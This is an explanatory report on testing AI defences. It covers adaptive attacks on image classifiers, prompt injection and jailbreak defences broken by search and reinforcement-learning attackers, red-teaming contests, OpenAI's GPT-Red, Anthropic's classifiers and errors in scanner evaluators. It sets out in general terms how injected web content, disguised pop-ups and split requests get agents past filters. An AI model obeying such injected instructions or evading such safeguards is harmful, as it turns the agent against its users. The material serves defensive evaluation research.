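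A factual disagreement about rounding in Sabre remains. According to Carlini, the developers first told him that rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had accidentally left it out of the released code. He says they later told him that the version without rounding matched their original experiments. Their published reply does not address this and predates the later versions of the code.

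### Standard tests and the best current scores

Researchers needed a common test, partly because people who tune their own attacks can make a defence look stronger by tuning the attacks badly. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to address this. Its four attacks have fixed settings, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, and it checks automatically whether they have finished improving. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that searches at random, so it may still work against a defence that makes the model's gradients unreliable.

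RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on robust image classifiers, with set limits on how much the attack may change each image. It also records the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated with another attack, and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Its leading entries are below. A limit of 8/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

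| Images | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

Wang and colleagues set a higher ImageNet record outside the leaderboard, with 71.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, also at 4/255. Their model has one billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images.

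These scores reflect real progress. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues now has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent. The best entry had reached about 66 per cent by late 2020. The current leader, released in 2024, was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so researchers may since have done better elsewhere.

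The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, which would still be poor protection against an attacker who can try several images. The model misclassifies about 6 in 100 images without an attack and 26 in 100 under attack. If a white-box attacker altered ten randomly chosen images, the chance that the model would misclassify at least one is 1 − 0.7371¹⁰, or about 95 per cent.

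AutoAttack is also a static test. Croce and Hein presented it as a complement to adaptive attacks, but Sabre's developers used it in place of one. Attacks fitted to the defence have lowered the scores of some RobustBench entries. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an adversarially trained model, scored 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and would have led the table. Its score fell to 73.10 per cent under a version of PGD that accounted for the filtering step. Another entry, which adds a different kind of layer to a robust model, dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers included attacks built against that model.

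The ImageNet figure in the table is an AutoAttack score for a model that also uses MeanSparse, so an attack tailored to the defence might lower it by a few points too.

### AI agents as testers

PGD needs little human effort once somebody has written the code. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms of this kind, which need little computation, break defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could by hand. Skill is needed to read a defence's code, find out what makes the gradients unreliable and adapt the attack, though this work can now be partly automated.

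In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences. To build the benchmark, they narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 that described distinct defences and came with public code. After spending a few hours on each, they could run the code for only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and a security team trying a published defence can expect the same difficulty. Some of the 46 papers provided more than one defence, so the benchmark has 51 defences from real research code. It also includes 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

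An agent receives the code, a limit on the permitted change and 1,000 images. It succeeds if its altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half the original figure. The team split the task into stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in this first set of results, got through them as follows:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
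| Calculate slopes through the defence | 22 |
| Carry out a successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 11 |

Most of the agents' failures came before the attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this old version does not have, so those defences may be no more robust than the rest.

In the conference version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 per cent of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37 per cent. The combination succeeded on 87 per cent of the teaching exercises, so tests on tidy code greatly overstated what these agents could do with ordinary research code. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which may have been in the models' training data. In the earlier version of the study, however, giving the model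 the relevant attack paper did not raise its success rate much.

These figures are for models from 2025, and agents have become much better at software work since then. *Claudini* (2026) provides related evidence for language models, with AI agents designing white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. The 37 per cent is therefore best treated as a minimum for what current agents could do to published classifier defences.

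### What cheap attacks mean for a defence tested once

In the first set of results, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At $3.74 each, weekly attempts for a year would cost less than $200, not counting the time needed to check the results. Cost is therefore a weak reason to test a defence only once before release.

The agents in this benchmark had the defence's code and could run the classifier on their own machine. Unlike most criminals, the antivirus company from the earlier example has that access to its own filter, so automated testing could help the company before it helps attackers. The company would need to repeat the attack after each retraining and whenever better agents or attack methods appear. If it published its defence or a copy of its model leaked, attackers could run the same tests.

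An agent's failure to break a defence should not reassure the company much, as the TensorFlow 1 cases show. Its staff would need to check that the agent had run the real defence, obtained useful gradients and passed the basic checks from 2018. For example, they could remove the limit on how much the attack can change an input and see whether it then succeeds every time. An agent could also do much of this checking, but a person should look at any surprisingly good score.

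### Attacks that ignore the limit

All the scores above assume that an attacker can make only a small change to each input, and they can depend on how that change is measured. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model trained only against attacks that limit the largest change to any single number gains limited robustness to attacks limited by another measure, such as straight-line distance. The large models that Wang and colleagues trained in this way still improved on earlier ones by about 14 points under a straight-line limit, so greater scale seems to help, although the attack still had to stay within a fixed distance of the original image.

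Someone trying to get a banned picture past an online filter need not keep their changes within the limit used in these tests. They could crop the picture, cover part of it, redraw it or take another photograph, perhaps without calculating a gradient. A model that resists every change within 8/255 might fail against all of these. But the white-box attacker in the laboratory knows more about the model than most outsiders would. The model's accuracy in use could therefore be above the 73.71 per cent robust accuracy measured in the laboratory or far below it, depending on the attacker.

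These limits fit malware badly, so it needs a different kind of test. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used language models to choose which features of a malicious app to alter, and tested the results on three kinds of detector. The attack took about three attempts per altered sample on average, with ten allowed. An antivirus company would learn more from running this kind of test on its own filter, with working malware, than from a defence's rank on an image leaderboard.

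## Laboratory tests of defences for language models

An image attack can change a colour value slightly, such as from 120 to 121, but words cannot be changed by such small amounts. A limit on the size of each change, such as 8/255, therefore has no natural equivalent in text. Testers of language models usually let the attacker write anything but restrict where the text can go. The attacker controls the user's message in a jailbreak test, and one item that the model reads, such as an email or web page, in a prompt injection test.

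PGD works badly on text for the same reason, which has made strong attacks harder to automate. Many developers tested their defences on static test sets instead and reported that almost no attacks got through.

### Four kinds of defence

The report-writing model in the antivirus product has to read files that criminals wrote. The company could try to protect it in four ways.

Adding instructions to the prompt is the defence that takes the fewest resources. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted file, so the model reads the request last. RPO uses automated attacks to find wording that makes jailbreaks less likely to work.

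The company could also train the model on known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks. All three depend on the model generalising to attacks that were not in its training data.

Guardrail filters are the third option. When a filter flags something, the system blocks it or returns a standard refusal. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small text classifiers that their developers trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product whose design is not public.

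Hidden checks depend on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's task with a request for a summary in the second run. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions in the content it read.

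### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and 12 colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences of these kinds in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used four families of attack, all of which repeatedly propose attacks, score them and use the best to write more.

- Gradient attacks calculate slopes, as PGD does, and convert the result back into words. The researchers found these unreliable on text and used them only against RPO.
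- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model. It writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. Training then makes the more successful approaches more likely.
- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to write new versions of the promising ones. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- People attacked the defences in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

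For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automatic evaluator can count a failed attack as a success.

The researchers tested eight of the 12 defences on AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent office tasks that involve email, calendars or Slack messages, and plants the attacker's instructions in the content the agent reads. Code checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. AgentDojo comes only with static attacks, so the researchers ran their own on 80 of its test cases. The table gives the results of the search attack. The underlying model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last.

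| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
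| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign (its own model) | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The main text of the study gives the success rate of static attacks on MetaSecAlign as 2 per cent, which makes the rise to 96 per cent under adaptive attacks slightly steeper. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, when added to MetaSecAlign's model, also had static attack success rates in the low single figures and adaptive rates of 99 per cent.

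The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98 per cent of the time, and against StruQ and Circuit Breakers every time. They also got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do a different task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

Keeping MELON's workings secret gave little protection. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a success rate of 76 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

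GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other underlying models. The search succeeded against it 75 per cent of the time with no defence, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test that. AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded 0 per cent of the time on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so they could not have been used to distinguish a good defence from a useless one on that model.

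### People and automated search

Participants in the contest beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search was run only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search beat the other two. Skilled people were therefore better than this search in 2025, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

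The contest also ran each challenge with and without the defence, without telling participants which was which. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3 per cent with it off. A filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who tried which challenge and how hard they tried. MELON looked better here than in the automated tests. It cut the success rate from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the rate rose slightly for one version of GPT-5.

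### An attacker with ample resources

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence works, regardless of how much effort it takes to break. The assumption is standard in cryptography, where a good cipher holds because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, does not provide that level of protection.

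That is a sensible standard for a researcher who says a defence is robust, but most of the people who attack a company's guardrail will not spend a day on a GPU cluster. The study calls filters limited but useful, because they are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated attacks.

Whether filters stop an unsophisticated attacker depends on the product, if AgentDojo's static attacks are a fair stand-in for one. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped all of these attacks and Protect AI's detector stopped about half. PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost no difference, as the attacks succeeded 26 and 28 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent with no filter. The two better filters also disrupted ordinary work the most, cutting the share of tasks the agent completed from 74 per cent to 39. An antivirus company would have to decide whether it could sell a report-writing agent that fails that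 often.

The study left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

### What ten attempts reveal

Even a modest attacker can show the weakness of static tests. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used a small language model as the attacker and gave it ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. They targeted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download.

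The researchers compared Spotlighting with a "self-reminder", a note in the prompt about the model's safety obligations, and with their own layered defence. The layered defence combines both kinds of prompt instruction and adds an output check, in which the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context and blocks it if it looks harmful.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
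|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Spotlighting and the self-reminder performed about equally well in the static tests, but after ten attempts, attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Spotlighting as against the self-reminder.

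Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the static test broke the layered defence on 11. An attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed broke it on 41, and one that could read the replies broke it on 48. Making refusals less informative is therefore unlikely to help much.

If each attempt had independently succeeded at the static rate of 9.7 per cent, ten attempts would have broken the layered defence on about 64 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 45 per cent, so the defence was probably much harder to break on some requests than on others.

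These models are far smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, and ten attempts is a small number. The results are good evidence that a static score overstates protection, but they give little indication of the success rate to expect on a large commercial model.

### Static tests that are too easy

A static test can also be misleading if its attacks are too obvious. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that browse websites for a user. Older tests used pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, and several defences stopped nearly all of them. The new benchmark has 360 pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices, and the harmful destination does not appear on screen.

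The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. On average, the attacks made agents complete the harmful action about 92 per cent of the time, whether the agents saw only screenshots or also got a list of the page's buttons and fields.

That average is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems, because the original pages already succeeded 89 to 92 per cent of the time with no defence, and most of the defences hardly affected them. Adaptation mattered against the few defences that did work on the original pages. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the original pages to 15.9 per cent on one type of agent, but the revised pages reached 80.6 per cent. Nearly all of its early alarms had come from a measure of the page's visual complexity and had little to do with the deception.

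Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. Its failure rate fell to 0 per cent, but it also raised false alarms on 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77 per cent for the other. The test was also static, because nobody revised the attacks to get past the retrained detector.

The agent in the main tests was an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might have resisted the pop-ups better. Still, the defences themselves added little protection, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found a year earlier.

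### Checking the answer as well as the request

Most of the layered defence's protection came from the output check. On Qwen, static attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time against the two kinds of prompt instruction combined, barely less often than against Spotlighting alone. Adding the output check cut the rate to 9.7 per cent. Both kinds of instruction depend on the model continuing to obey them while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the output check runs in a separate context that does not contain that text.

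The output check can only catch harm that the model detects, and Llama seems to have detected it better than Qwen. The full defence also refused more harmless requests. On a test using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. Most of the extra refusals came from the prompt instructions, so a version with only the output check might offer a better trade-off, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test one against the adaptive attacker.

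To save resources, an earlier version of their defence protected only requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. A lightweight first filter can badly weaken a good defence if nothing checks the requests it lets through.

Anthropic uses a first filter that needs little compute on a much larger scale. Its "constitutional classifiers" are guardrails against jailbreaks, mainly for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it increased compute use by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, these drawbacks made the first version less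 practical to deploy.

The first version of Anthropic's classifier judged requests and answers separately. Attackers could get past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or by having the model disguise its answer. The new version reads the request and the answer together. It cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50 per cent more computing power.

To save money, Anthropic put a simpler check, called a probe, in front of the stronger classifier. The probe uses numbers that the language model already calculates internally as it writes, so it needs very little extra computation. It examines every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to the classifier. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't lead directly to a refusal. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that the whole system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and refuses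 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions. These results are far better than those of the four filters in the 2025 study, but Anthropic ran its own tests, and its classifiers look for a narrow range of harmful content. PIGuard and the other filters have to recognise any instruction that conflicts with the user's wishes, even one that looks ordinary.

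Focusing on universal jailbreaks also makes the safeguards look stronger. An early test of the first version offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and no participant found one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argued in 2025 that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. This criticism is fair if one answer could do serious harm. It matters less if an attacker needs reliable help with a long series of questions, which is the case Anthropic had in mind.

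### Contests on leading models

Public contests test leading models against attackers the developer did not choose. The company Gray Swan AI ran one on prompt injection in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attacker had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user.

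Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are much lower than the 90 per cent or more in the automated tests, but the two measure different things. The contest rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those by beginners and trial runs that nobody submitted for judging. The automated rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. A model could therefore have a low rate in the contest and a high one in the automated tests.

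Participants also had some unrealistic advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn and could not react to what the agent did next.

The contest's scenarios covered coding, the use of graphical interfaces and the kind of tool use in AgentDojo. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat it with new scenarios and models because they expect any fixed collection of attacks to go out of date quickly. Attacks also succeeded against Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection. They succeeded more often from partway through the contest, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and kept using it.

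### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues blamed the failure of training-based defences on their use of fixed or weak attacks. OpenAI has since tried something closer to the adversarial training used for image classifiers. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger effort.

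*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack other models. In the prompt injection exercises, GPT-Red received a goal and control of one item that an agent would read, such as a web page or an email. It could test drafts on the target before submitting a final version, and it earned a reward if the attack worked and kept to the rules. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both sides learned during the exercises.

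When early attackers trained against a single defender, they often settled on one narrow type of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The whole run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. The human figure is an average, so it isn't comparable with the 100 per cent that people reached collectively in the 2025 study. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test its drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants without this ability and much better with it. Even so, human skill no longer looks like the clear advantage over automated attacks that it did in October 2025.

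OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How robust the result looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks in the user's own message | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the copy of the Gray Swan contest | under 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The first row covers jailbreaks that try to override a developer's instructions, such as an order to keep a code secret. OpenAI calls these jailbreaks direct prompt injections. The last row is the best guide to performance against unfamiliar attacks, although it includes some grading errors. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the original contest. This result is also static, because the people who wrote them had never tried them on GPT-5.6.

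The improvement over earlier models is large. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6. This class was the most successful in the Gray Swan contest. OpenAI says the training did not reduce general ability or lead to more refusals of legitimate requests. If so, it offers a better trade-off than most of the filters.

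GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6 to resist its style of attack, which weakens the test. GPT-Red had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better. GPT-Red was also trained less on long conversations, images and requests for harmful content, so the results are weaker evidence about robustness in those areas. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

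### How much harder a defence makes an attack

A defence that eventually fails may still be worth having if it greatly delays the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest measurements of this delay. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, it also timed experts searching for one that worked on questions about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort, and the institute expects a beginner would need far longer.

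A delay like this will make many would-be attackers give up, and it gives the developer more chances to notice repeated attempts and close the account. A jailbreak may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut Claude's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. The institute also argues that if safeguards on the most capable systems delay misuse, governments and companies can prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

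But some defences add little effort for attackers. The institute found much weaker protection on some systems, and for subjects other than biological misuse. Safeguards on downloadable models are especially easy to remove. In the 2025 study, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries needed to break Gemini only from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, but a program can send that many queries quickly.

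Once one attacker has found a working attack, others may be able to reuse it. In the Gray Swan contest, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Reuse was less successful in the ten-attempt study, where only 7 per cent of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed against Llama with the same defence. If an attack can be reused, the seven hours of expert work needed to find it protect the system only until somebody publishes it.

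Delay probably helps less against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. A person looking for forbidden information has to keep questioning the model, often from an account that the developer can close. Someone who plants instructions in files or web pages can develop them on a private copy of a similar agent and then send them to thousands of targets. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and found that, unchanged, they succeeded 84 to 95 per cent of the time on two others behind the same defences.

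The antivirus company can measure the delay for its own product by running an attack like Bayoumi and colleagues' on its report-writer with each guardrail in turn, and recording how many attempts each break takes. Their ten-attempt attack took about four minutes per harmful request on one consumer graphics card, and about 165 hours for all eight combinations of model and defence.

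## How reliable the scanners' own measurements are

To count how many attempts it takes to break a defence, a tester has to decide which attempts worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A company that runs a scanner over thousands of prompts usually relies on the scanner's evaluator for this, and the evaluator can make many mistakes.

### From a prompt to a percentage

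Suppose the antivirus company runs garak on its report-writing model. garak sends an attack prompt, such as a suspicious file containing text that tells the model to report no malware. An evaluator labels the model's reply 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 if not. According to garak's *FAQ*, the tool collects several replies to each prompt because a model's answers vary. It then reports how often the attacks worked.

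Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR(E) = (1/N) × [E(x₁, M(x₁)) + … + E(x_N, M(x_N))]

Here x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, M(x₁) is the model's reply to the first prompt, and E is the evaluator. The rate depends on E as well as M, so a new evaluator can change it even if every reply stays the same.

Most evaluators are either keyword rules or language models. Keyword rules search the reply for fixed strings. Some count an attack as successful when they find a forbidden phrase, and others when they find no refusal, such as "I cannot help". These rules need almost no computing power and always give the same reply the same label, but the label can be wrong. For example, the report-writer might resist an attack by answering, "This file is ransomware. It also contains text asking AI systems to report no malware." A rule that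 looks for "no malware" would count the attack as successful, and so would a rule that looks for a missing refusal.

A judge is a language model used as an evaluator. It reads the prompt and the reply and follows written instructions about what counts as success. A judge would probably get this example right, but it costs more to run and can misapply its instructions.

### Errors in real scans

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on four models, using about 5,000 prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the reported success rate for jailbreaks ranged from 7 per cent with PyRIT to 45 per cent with CyberSecEval, partly because each scanner uses its own prompts.

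The researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to measure the evaluators separately. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37 per cent. PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on judges, were the most reliable.

Some of the mistakes were very simple. One keyword rule counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even in a reply agreeing to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. A judge marked an answer as a refusal because it contained one, even though the forbidden advice followed.

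These were 2024 versions of the scanners. Erez and colleagues tested a later version of garak, 0.13.2, on three models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI. They ran 25 attack categories three times on each model, producing about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Grok-4.1 and garak's default evaluators, most of which are keyword rules, then judged the same replies. Their verdicts differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six categories.

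Disagreement doesn't reveal which evaluator is right, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories. The default evaluators matched its labels 72 per cent of the time, and Grok did so 89 per cent of the time. The table gives some of the categories behind these averages.

| Attack category | Default evaluator's accuracy | Grok's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
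| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Reproducing training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 2 per cent suggests that the default evaluator used nearly the opposite definition of success or had a fault. The default evaluators did better than Grok in four categories, including reproducing training text, where an exact match is a sensible test. Grok and the default evaluators both did badly on controversial topics, perhaps because it is unclear what should count as a success.

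This study's weakness is that its reference labels come mainly from another language model. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them. If 7 per cent of all GPT-5.2's labels are wrong, the default evaluators' true accuracy could be as high as 79 per cent and Grok's as low as 82 per cent. Grok would still be ahead, but perhaps by much less than 17 points.

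Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a test on 6,642 replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Human reviewers judged 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, to be harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The test left out replies that the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals, so judges would probably be more accurate over a whole scan. The test is a better guide to their accuracy on flagged replies, which are the ones a security team would read.

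Erez and colleagues also estimated that success rates could be off by up to 33 points in either direction, even with Grok as the judge. They based this margin on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed within a category. A rate would be off by the full margin only if all the disagreements went the same way, so most of the errors are probably smaller.

### The arithmetic of evaluator error

Let p be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of successes that the evaluator catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that on average

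reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term counts real successes and the second counts false alarms. Suppose an evaluator catches 63 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of failures. These rates are illustrative, though the first would match the worst case in Brokman and colleagues, a 37 per cent error, if that error consisted entirely of missed successes.

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
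|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | about 13% |
| 21% | about 21% |
| 50% | about 37% |
| 100% | 63% |

This evaluator overstates how often attacks succeed against strong models and understates how often they succeed against weak ones. If a defence cut the true attack success rate from 50 to 5 per cent, a reduction of nine-tenths, the reported rate would fall by only about two-thirds.

False alarms also waste staff time. If 5 per cent of 1,000 attacks succeeded, the evaluator would flag about 127 replies, and only 32 of them would be real successes. When successes are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged replies even with a much better evaluator. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues labelled 1,040 replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks. A keyword rule that looked for refusals caught 41 of them. It also wrongly flagged 27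 failed attacks, which were less than 3 per cent of the failures but 40 per cent of everything it flagged.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. The Best-of-N attack can try up to 10,000 variations of one request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

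A company that knew s and f could calculate the true rate, but both can change from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time. The judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but its errors alone create a 14-point gap between the measured success rates, which are 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. In the example, the judge catches 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the second.

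Wan and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they used eight evaluators on the same replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3. By the researchers' own labels, a standard attack worked about equally often on the two models, at 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, partly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to help with bombs and other weapons. With another classifier, they were 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, because it missed many of the fake news stories and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. This second gap could be due to chance.

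Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Of the 76 research papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five contained an original definition of harm, and 23 contained none.

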